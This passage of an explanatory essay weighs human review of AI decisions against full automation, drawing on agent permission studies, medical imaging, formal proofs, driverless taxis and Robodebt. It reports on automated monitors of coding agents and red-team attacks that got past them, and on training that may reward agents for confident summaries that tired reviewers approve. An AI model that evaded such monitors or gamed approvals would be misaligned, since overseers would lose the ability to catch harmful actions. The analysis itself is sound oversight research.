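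Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may be real but temporary. Even a temporary loss would matter if a hospital's software failed, because its doctors, like the Polish ones, would have been using AI until recently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study. By contrast, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates did not fall over three years of using AI, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a "reassuring signal".

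### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, such as reading files, running programs and sending messages. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and METR finds that it is doubling roughly every 3.6 months on its tasks, most of which involve software.

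By definition, the agent fails half of all tasks of that length, and the reviewer has to find the failure somewhere in more than three working days' worth of output. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, one task takes 2.7 hours to check. At METR's rate of growth, in less than six months a task would take a full day to check. A program can do the checking when the answer is a number or a passed test, so the burden on people comes from tasks where someone has to judge the result.

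Many agents therefore ask for permission along the way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Most of these actions are harmless, so the high approval rate need not mean that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the agent's overall plans. They may think harder about a plan than about another command in a long series, or they may have more opinions about plans.

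Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study, and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). An automated check that uses an AI classifier to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

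Adding human review to the automated check would also have helped little. People stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. The comparison leaves out harmless commands that the testers or the automated check might have blocked. Anthropic also sells the agent, which is more useful to customers if it can run for hours without interruption. The company made the automated check the default for many users in August 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

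Amazon has reached a similar view. In an interview that The Next Web reported on in June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, said that human approval "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He compares it to alarms in an emergency room, where new staff run to every beep but stop responding after enough false alarms, and nothing bad happens until a patient is in real trouble. Safety researchers call this normalisation of deviance. Brandwine thinks people who approve agents' actions all day decline in the same way, from good work to adequate work and "pretty quickly" to poor work.

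Brandwine would keep human approval for the few places that really need it. Elsewhere, Amazon relies on what he calls "accountability end to end", described in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026). Each agent has its own identity and narrow permissions, automated guardrails limit its actions, and a log records the person it acted for, who remains responsible for the result. Hembree notes that Amazon also has a commercial reason to dislike human checkpoints, because they slow down the agents it sells. The arrangement could also turn employees into moral crumple zones if they have to answer for thousands of actions they never saw.

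According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), Amazon's cloud business was offering a service in December 2026 that uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical proof, to block agents' actions that break a company's rules. Unlike a human reviewer, such a check does not tire after many requests, but it can enforce only the rules someone has thought to write.

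People sometimes stop what automated safeguards might miss. In an incident the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026, a human reviewer stopped a harmful code change that an agent had proposed. One case is not enough to estimate how many such changes get through, but it is a reason to keep a person reviewing steps where a mistake would be hard to undo.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

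Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people supervising agents run short of time, attention and skill together, partly because of how agents are designed. Users have to do their own work while supervising the agent, so each request for approval interrupts them. The agent also produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As they do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge they would need to challenge the agent, and the paper concludes that overseeing agents makes people less able to oversee them.

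They also describe how the damage could spread to the agent. Developers often use people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a system. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, even if no developer intends it. These are even easier to approve without thought.

The paper argues for a position without testing it experimentally. It calls the training loop "potential", and much of its evidence of mental decline comes from self-reports and from studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. The Norwegian trial is evidence against a general claim that using AI destroys skill. The evidence that attention fades over a session is stronger because Anthropic measured the decline directly.

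Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, which a bank might apply as follows.

| Remedy | Example | Main limit it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The officer records a decision before seeing the tool's | Attention |
| Decision design | The officer reviews related actions together, and only those that need judgement | Time |
| Behavioural monitoring | A manager plants known errors and counts how many the officer catches | Attention |
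| Training and exercises | The officer regularly decides files without AI | Skill |
| Workload and scheduling | Officers take compulsory breaks and rotate between tasks | Attention |
| Role design | The bank stops rewarding officers for the number of files they clear | Time |

Planted errors let a manager measure an officer's vigilance without relying on the officer's own account. If the manager plants four a day and an attentive officer normally catches half, that officer will miss all four on about 6% of days, so one such day is weak evidence of inattention. An attentive officer would miss all 20 in a week only about one time in a million, so a manager who sees this should give the officer a break or retraining. The planted files also double the number of mistakes the officer meets. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers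 could use for other purposes.

Some other remedies have weaker support. Recording a first decision did not help the doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, who often gave up correct answers to follow a failing system. Users may also dislike tools that slow them down, so a company that offers them could lose users to faster competitors.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Their argument about speed is persuasive, given METR's figures, but their argument about adaptation in general is less so, since users who reject 39% of plans are evidently still thinking. Most research on human oversight has dealt with conventional AI, as *Human oversight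 of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so there is little long-term evidence either way.

### A second machine to check the first

An AI system could also help the reviewer. Suppose the bank adds a checker that reads all 400 of the day's files and flags 20, including three of the four mistakes. The officer can spend ten minutes on each flagged file and finish in 3 hours and 20 minutes. About one flagged file in seven is wrong, so mistakes are no longer so rare that the officer stops watching for them.

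The officer also now depends on the checker, because he or she never sees the fourth mistake and will not notice if the checker starts to miss more. The danger is greatest when the tool and the checker make the same mistake, such as treating seasonal farm income as unemployment. An outsider familiar with the checker may also learn to get past it. When Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its automated check, the check missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after improvements.

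Explanations meant to help reviewers carry a different risk. Mitchell and colleagues warn that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system more than they should. An officer who reads only the checker's summary of a file has not reviewed the file itself. Machine checks are safer for facts that need no judgement, such as whether two figures match, and the officer can use the time saved to read the original documents.

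The officer in this example still has more than four hours left. The bank could have the officer use that time to decide 20 randomly chosen files that the checker did not flag, without any AI help. This would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, keep the officer in practice and provide a random audit that can expose confident mistakes. But with one mistake a day among 380 unflagged files, the officer would come across one only about every 19 working days, and would still have to recognise it.

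## When full automation is justified

If officers rarely encounter a mistake and may not recognise one, the bank could stop asking them to approve decisions. Whether the bank should do so depends partly on what officers add when each decision is made.

Oversight is a reason to keep a reviewer when someone has to weigh facts that arrive only with the case. For instance, a child protection algorithm that does not use the new report cannot replace a social worker who has read it. But a reviewer can also make a system harder to oversee. A bank officer who reviews a tool's output may add mistakes, treat groups differently, or sincerely give reasons that came from the tool. An auditor then has to separate the officer's effect on decisions from the tool's, and can rerun only the tool. Without the officer, the auditor has one log and one tool to test. However, the bank also loses the officer's overrides,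 and a run of them can be the first sign that the tool has gone wrong.

### Five conditions and how to measure them

Before removing the reviewer, an institution should know that the system does at least as well alone as with a reviewer, both overall and for each group. The bank could send half its files, chosen at random, to the tool alone and half to the tool plus an officer. Suppose each half contains 5,000 files and 5% of the decisions in each are wrong. The margin of error on the difference in error rates is about ±0.9 percentage points, so the bank can rule out a large loss of accuracy. If seasonal farmers make up 5% of applicants, each half contains only 250 of them, and the margin for farmers is ±3.8 points. The tool alone could be wrong about farmers three points more often without the bank being able to tell. The bank would need 20 times as many farmers' files to measure their error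 rates as precisely as the overall rates.

The outcomes must also become known soon enough for someone to notice a failure. The number of people a fault harms before anyone stops it is roughly:

decisions per day × increase in the error rate × days until someone notices

Suppose a bank's automated tool decides 400 loan applications a day, and a faulty update raises its error rate by two percentage points, adding eight wrong decisions a day. If an audit finds the fault after 90 days, 720 people will have received a wrong decision because of it. If the bank discovers the fault only through loan defaults after two years, the number is 5,840. The bank can decide in advance how many such errors it would accept and use that limit to work out how often to audit.

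Full automation is justified only if people can appeal and the institution can undo its errors. A small number of appeals is weak evidence that the system makes few errors. If an audit finds 100 wrong refusals and only five of those applicants had appealed, the right of appeal is not protecting the other 95.

Full automation requires a known range of cases, with any case outside that range sent to a person. A bank can test this by adding files unlike any the tool has seen, such as one from a fisherman whose boat has just sunk, and counting how many the tool refers to a person. Checking the tool's confidence scores is not enough, because it may give a high score to a wrong decision.

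Finally, a named body must be accountable for the system. Refusal letters should name that body, and it needs the power to switch the system off and a duty to pay for the harm the system causes.

The condition about performance is the most disputed. Leo XIV holds that people must never delegate certain decisions, and Ben Green would ban police facial recognition however accurate it became, so neither would accept a good test result as sufficient. Coglianese and Lai require only that a system improve on what people do now. A system could meet that standard and still do worse than the same people using it as an aid.

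Green also objects to relying on appeals, since a remedy may come after the damage. David Kirchhoffer wants the people who exercise oversight at key points to bear moral responsibility, whereas Chiodo and colleagues would rather share liability than place it on one operator. Few people dispute in principle that failures should be noticed early or that unusual cases should be referred to someone else, but these conditions are hard to meet, as Recht's example of medical risk scores that go unchanged for decades illustrates.

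### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist. According to the company's press release, reproduced in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), the software may report only the examinations it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate applies to organised screening, so it does not cover women who see a doctor because of a symptom. Vara acknowledges that some screening guidelines do not yet permit the practice and does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

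The certificate is a CE mark, which a company needs to sell a medical device in the EU. A notified body, an organisation that EU governments authorise to assess products, examined the software. Vara has not named the body, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

The evidence on performance is indirect. Vara cites PRAIM, a study of about 463,000 women at 12 German sites. With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. But The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, in which radiologists still read the scans. The study is good evidence that the software helps radiologists, but it did not test what happens when they never see the scan. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, so the two groups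 of women may have differed. MedTech Dive reports that Vara funded the study.

The Norwegian study that Yao and Chae discuss comes closer, though it used past scans and a different type of breast imaging. Suppose radiologists would find 600 cancers in a programme that screens 100,000 women, and the AI clears 70,000 of those women by itself. If the AI missed 2.7% of the cancers, as that study estimated, about 16 of the 600 would be among the women it cleared. The programme might still find more cancers if radiologists used the time they saved to read the remaining scans better, but it would need a trial to find out.

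Those 16 cancers would be hard to notice. They amount to about one in 4,300 cleared scans, so a random audit of 300 would have about a 7% chance of including one. The women would learn of the mistake when a symptom appeared or at their next screening, by which time treatment may be harder, and an apology or compensation cannot reverse the delay.

Vara's safeguard is a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks each site's equipment, daily performance, cancer detection and recalls, and returns the site to full reading by radiologists if the figures fall outside set limits. The detection rate alone would be slow to reveal a fault. A site that screens 2,000 women a month and finds 6 cancers per 1,000 expects 12 a month, with chance variation of three or four either way. If the software began to miss a quarter of them, the site would find nine, which is within that normal range. Over a year,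 the fall from 144 to 108 would be clear. Other signals, such as a change of X-ray equipment, could trigger the return to radiologists much sooner, but only for faults that show up in those signals.

Vara says ATMON provides the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require. People may oversee a site as a whole, but they are out of the loop when the software clears an individual woman's scan. The Act's oversight duty does not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so no regulator has yet tested Vara's interpretation through enforcement.

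### AI as the second reader

The British EDITH trial, which began in November 2026, takes a smaller step. Its entry in a public trial register, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 screening centres. Each centre uses one of three methods, chosen at random for each clinic day. Under the standard method, two experts read each mammogram. Under the second, one expert reads it and then AI replaces the second expert. Under the third, AI first rates the likelihood of cancer, then one expert reads the low-rated scans and two read the high-rated ones. When readers disagree about whether to recall a woman, another expert or a panel decides.

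In a UK trial of AI for breast cancer detection, an AI method must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000, to count as a meaningful improvement. Britain screens more than two million women a year, so at those thresholds a national programme would find about 2,000 more cancers and recall up to 4,000 more women annually. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who leads the trial with Fiona Gilbert, wants to avoid needless recalls and the diagnosis of mild disease that would never have caused symptoms, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). A count of cancers found does not distinguish such disease from dangerous tumours, so the researchers will also record the size, type and grade of the cancers and follow women for three years to count those that screening missed.

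EDITH will report results by age, ethnicity, social position and breast density. The Swedish MASAI trial could not report results by ethnicity. Even a trial of EDITH's size gives little evidence about small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the women would have about 11,000 members under each method. If screening normally finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women, it would find 88 in that group, and finding one more per 1,000 would raise the total to 99. Chance alone could produce a difference of about 27, so the trial could easily miss a real gain or loss for that group.

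Women can refuse AI and have two experts read their scans instead. Those who take part will not know which method the centre used, but they can complain to officials independent of the study, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026).

No woman in EDITH will have her scan cleared by AI alone, so the trial cannot directly justify Vara's form of triage. But near the end, the researchers will run several companies' tools on stored scans from the trial. By then they will know about many of the cancers that appeared later, and could count how many of those women's scans each tool would have cleared. That would be much better evidence than PRAIM provides on whether AI can safely read scans alone.

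Specialists disagree about how much the existing evidence shows. The oncologist Suzette Delaloge said in ESMO Daily Reporter's *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?* that nobody had yet formally demonstrated the value of AI as a second reader. Vara has nevertheless held a European certificate for that use since October 2025. In *RCR response to the DHSC’s announcement of funding for EDITH*, Katharine Halliday, then president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said that "expert clinical oversight will be essential" as the health service adopts AI. Her statement is compatible with AI replacing one of the two human readers, but hard to reconcile with it replacing both.

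### Proofs that a program checks

Mathematics is the clearest case for removing the human reviewer, because a program can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians have to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, including even the obvious steps. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones or from a few basic axioms.

In August 2026, dozens of AI agents wrote such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the proof has 13 million lines and that the only human mathematical input was occasional instructions about what to prove next. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents running a newer model had reproduced the result by November.

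A human reviewer could add almost nothing to Lean's check of the proof. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to finish, and would probably lose concentration long before then. Since the proof has passed Lean, nearly all of the reviewer's objections would be wrong, so overriding Lean because of them would do more harm than good.

People catch some errors in ordinary proofs but miss others for decades. Two months into checking Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reviewer asked a question that exposed a gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. A checking system from the company Axiom Math found that a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann relied on an assumption he had stated but never proved, according to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a Fortune article reposted by QOSHE.

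Lean cannot check whether the statement it verified is the one people meant. Without the word "positive", Fermat's theorem would be false, because 0³ + 5³ = 5³. A different mistake could make a statement trivially true, and Lean would accept the proof. Anthropic therefore used another program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean proofs. People still have to read that statement, but it is only a few lines long.

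Readers of a formal proof lose understanding, and Anthropic says such a proof should not replace an explanation that people can follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a multi-year effort to formalise the same theorem, praised the achievement as a sign that programs could soon check much of modern mathematics. He also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. A mathematician who wants to know why a theorem is true still needs a human-readable proof, but does not need to referee the formal one.

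Few other decisions have such a checker. A bank could use one to confirm that its tool followed a written lending rule in every case, but no program can prove that an applicant will repay.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has no reviewer because nobody could approve each turn of the wheel in time. The alternative is a safety driver who watches and takes over when needed, but Uber's operator failed in that role in 2018.

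The best-known evidence comes from Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same four metropolitan areas, using crashes up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, so people outside the cars benefited too.

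Waymo employees led the study, but the company has to report its crashes to the federal government, and outsiders can check many of them. A bigger limitation is that human drivers do not always report minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many went unreported. The study also did not compare the cars with the same cars carrying a safety driver. The evidence therefore meets Coglianese and Lai's standard of improving on what people do now, but not the stricter condition, which requires a comparison with the same system under human review.

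Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The Waymo study covered about a fifth of that distance. Safety problems can be detected earlier from non-fatal crashes, which are more common and which people usually notice at once.

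The cars stay within mapped areas and can ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations, but they can still fail in familiar ones. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 similar cases in that school year. Waymo recalled the software in December, but the district said some cases had happened after an earlier update meant to fix the problem. The regulator opened another investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

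The school buses illustrate both sides of the argument about consistent rules. Because every car in the fleet could make the same mistake, the pattern was easy to see and one correction might have fixed them all. But the first correction evidently wasn't enough, and if someone had died before the company fixed the problem, no later correction could have undone that.

Holding a company answerable for an automated system depends on honest reports of what the system did. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car struck the pedestrian and dragged them about six metres as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits that month and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators. The regulator could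 take the cars off the road because it knew which company to act against and eventually obtained video of the incident.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why a simple calculation is not enough reason to remove people from a process. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but tax office records often gave only the total for the year or for a period of employment. The system spread that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the averages as actual income unless the person proved otherwise.

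A hypothetical student earns nothing for 13 fortnights while on benefits, then stops claiming and earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the next 13. The system averages the yearly total of 26,000 dollars to 1,000 a fortnight. If the rules cut the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 200 in a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of 400 dollars for each of the first 13 fortnights and bills the student 5,200 dollars, although the student owes nothing.

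Previously, officials often obtained payslips or contacted employers before claiming a debt. The scheme removed most of that work and left people to find records that could be several years old. An official who telephoned the student's employer would have found the mistake, but one who merely approved the system's sum would have signed the same notice. The calculation was consistent and easy to rerun, but that did not help because it was the wrong way to work out what someone owed.

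The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It failed every condition except early warning. Averaging was reliable only for people with steady earnings, but the system also applied it to people with irregular earnings, who are common among those moving on and off benefits. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method was inconsistent with the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor applied the ruling to everyone else, so the scheme continued until the government conceded a court case in November 2019.

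By then the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people under the scheme. It later refunded the money it had collected, but the commission heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. The scheme's outcomes were known early enough to stop it, but the departments and ministers responsible did not act on them. A monitoring system therefore needs someone with both the power and the duty to respond.

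The table compares the five cases with the conditions. The EDITH entry covers AI as a second reader, with one person still reading every scan.

| Case | At least as good without the reviewer | Failure noticed in time | Errors undone and appealed | Unusual cases go elsewhere | Named body answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vara's triage | Not shown; the main study kept radiologists | Partly; missed cancers emerge late | Not fully; a delayed diagnosis can cause lasting harm | Yes by design; public evidence is limited | Partly; the maker is known, the certifier is not |
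| EDITH | Under test, though small groups will remain uncertain | Partly; full results take years | Partly; another expert settles disagreements, but missed cancers emerge late | Yes; two people read scans the AI cannot process | Yes; two named sponsors |
| Machine-checked proofs | Yes, for correctness | Yes, when the checker runs | Yes; mathematicians can repair a proof | Yes; Lean rejects what it cannot verify | Partly; authors answer for the statement |
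| Driverless taxis | Better than human drivers on injuries; not compared with safety drivers | Yes for most crashes; slowly for death rates | No for serious injuries; victims can claim compensation | Partly; school buses exposed a gap | Yes, if companies report honestly |
| Robodebt | No | Warnings came early, but officials did not act | Too late for many; appeals did not correct other cases | No | No; those in charge failed to act |
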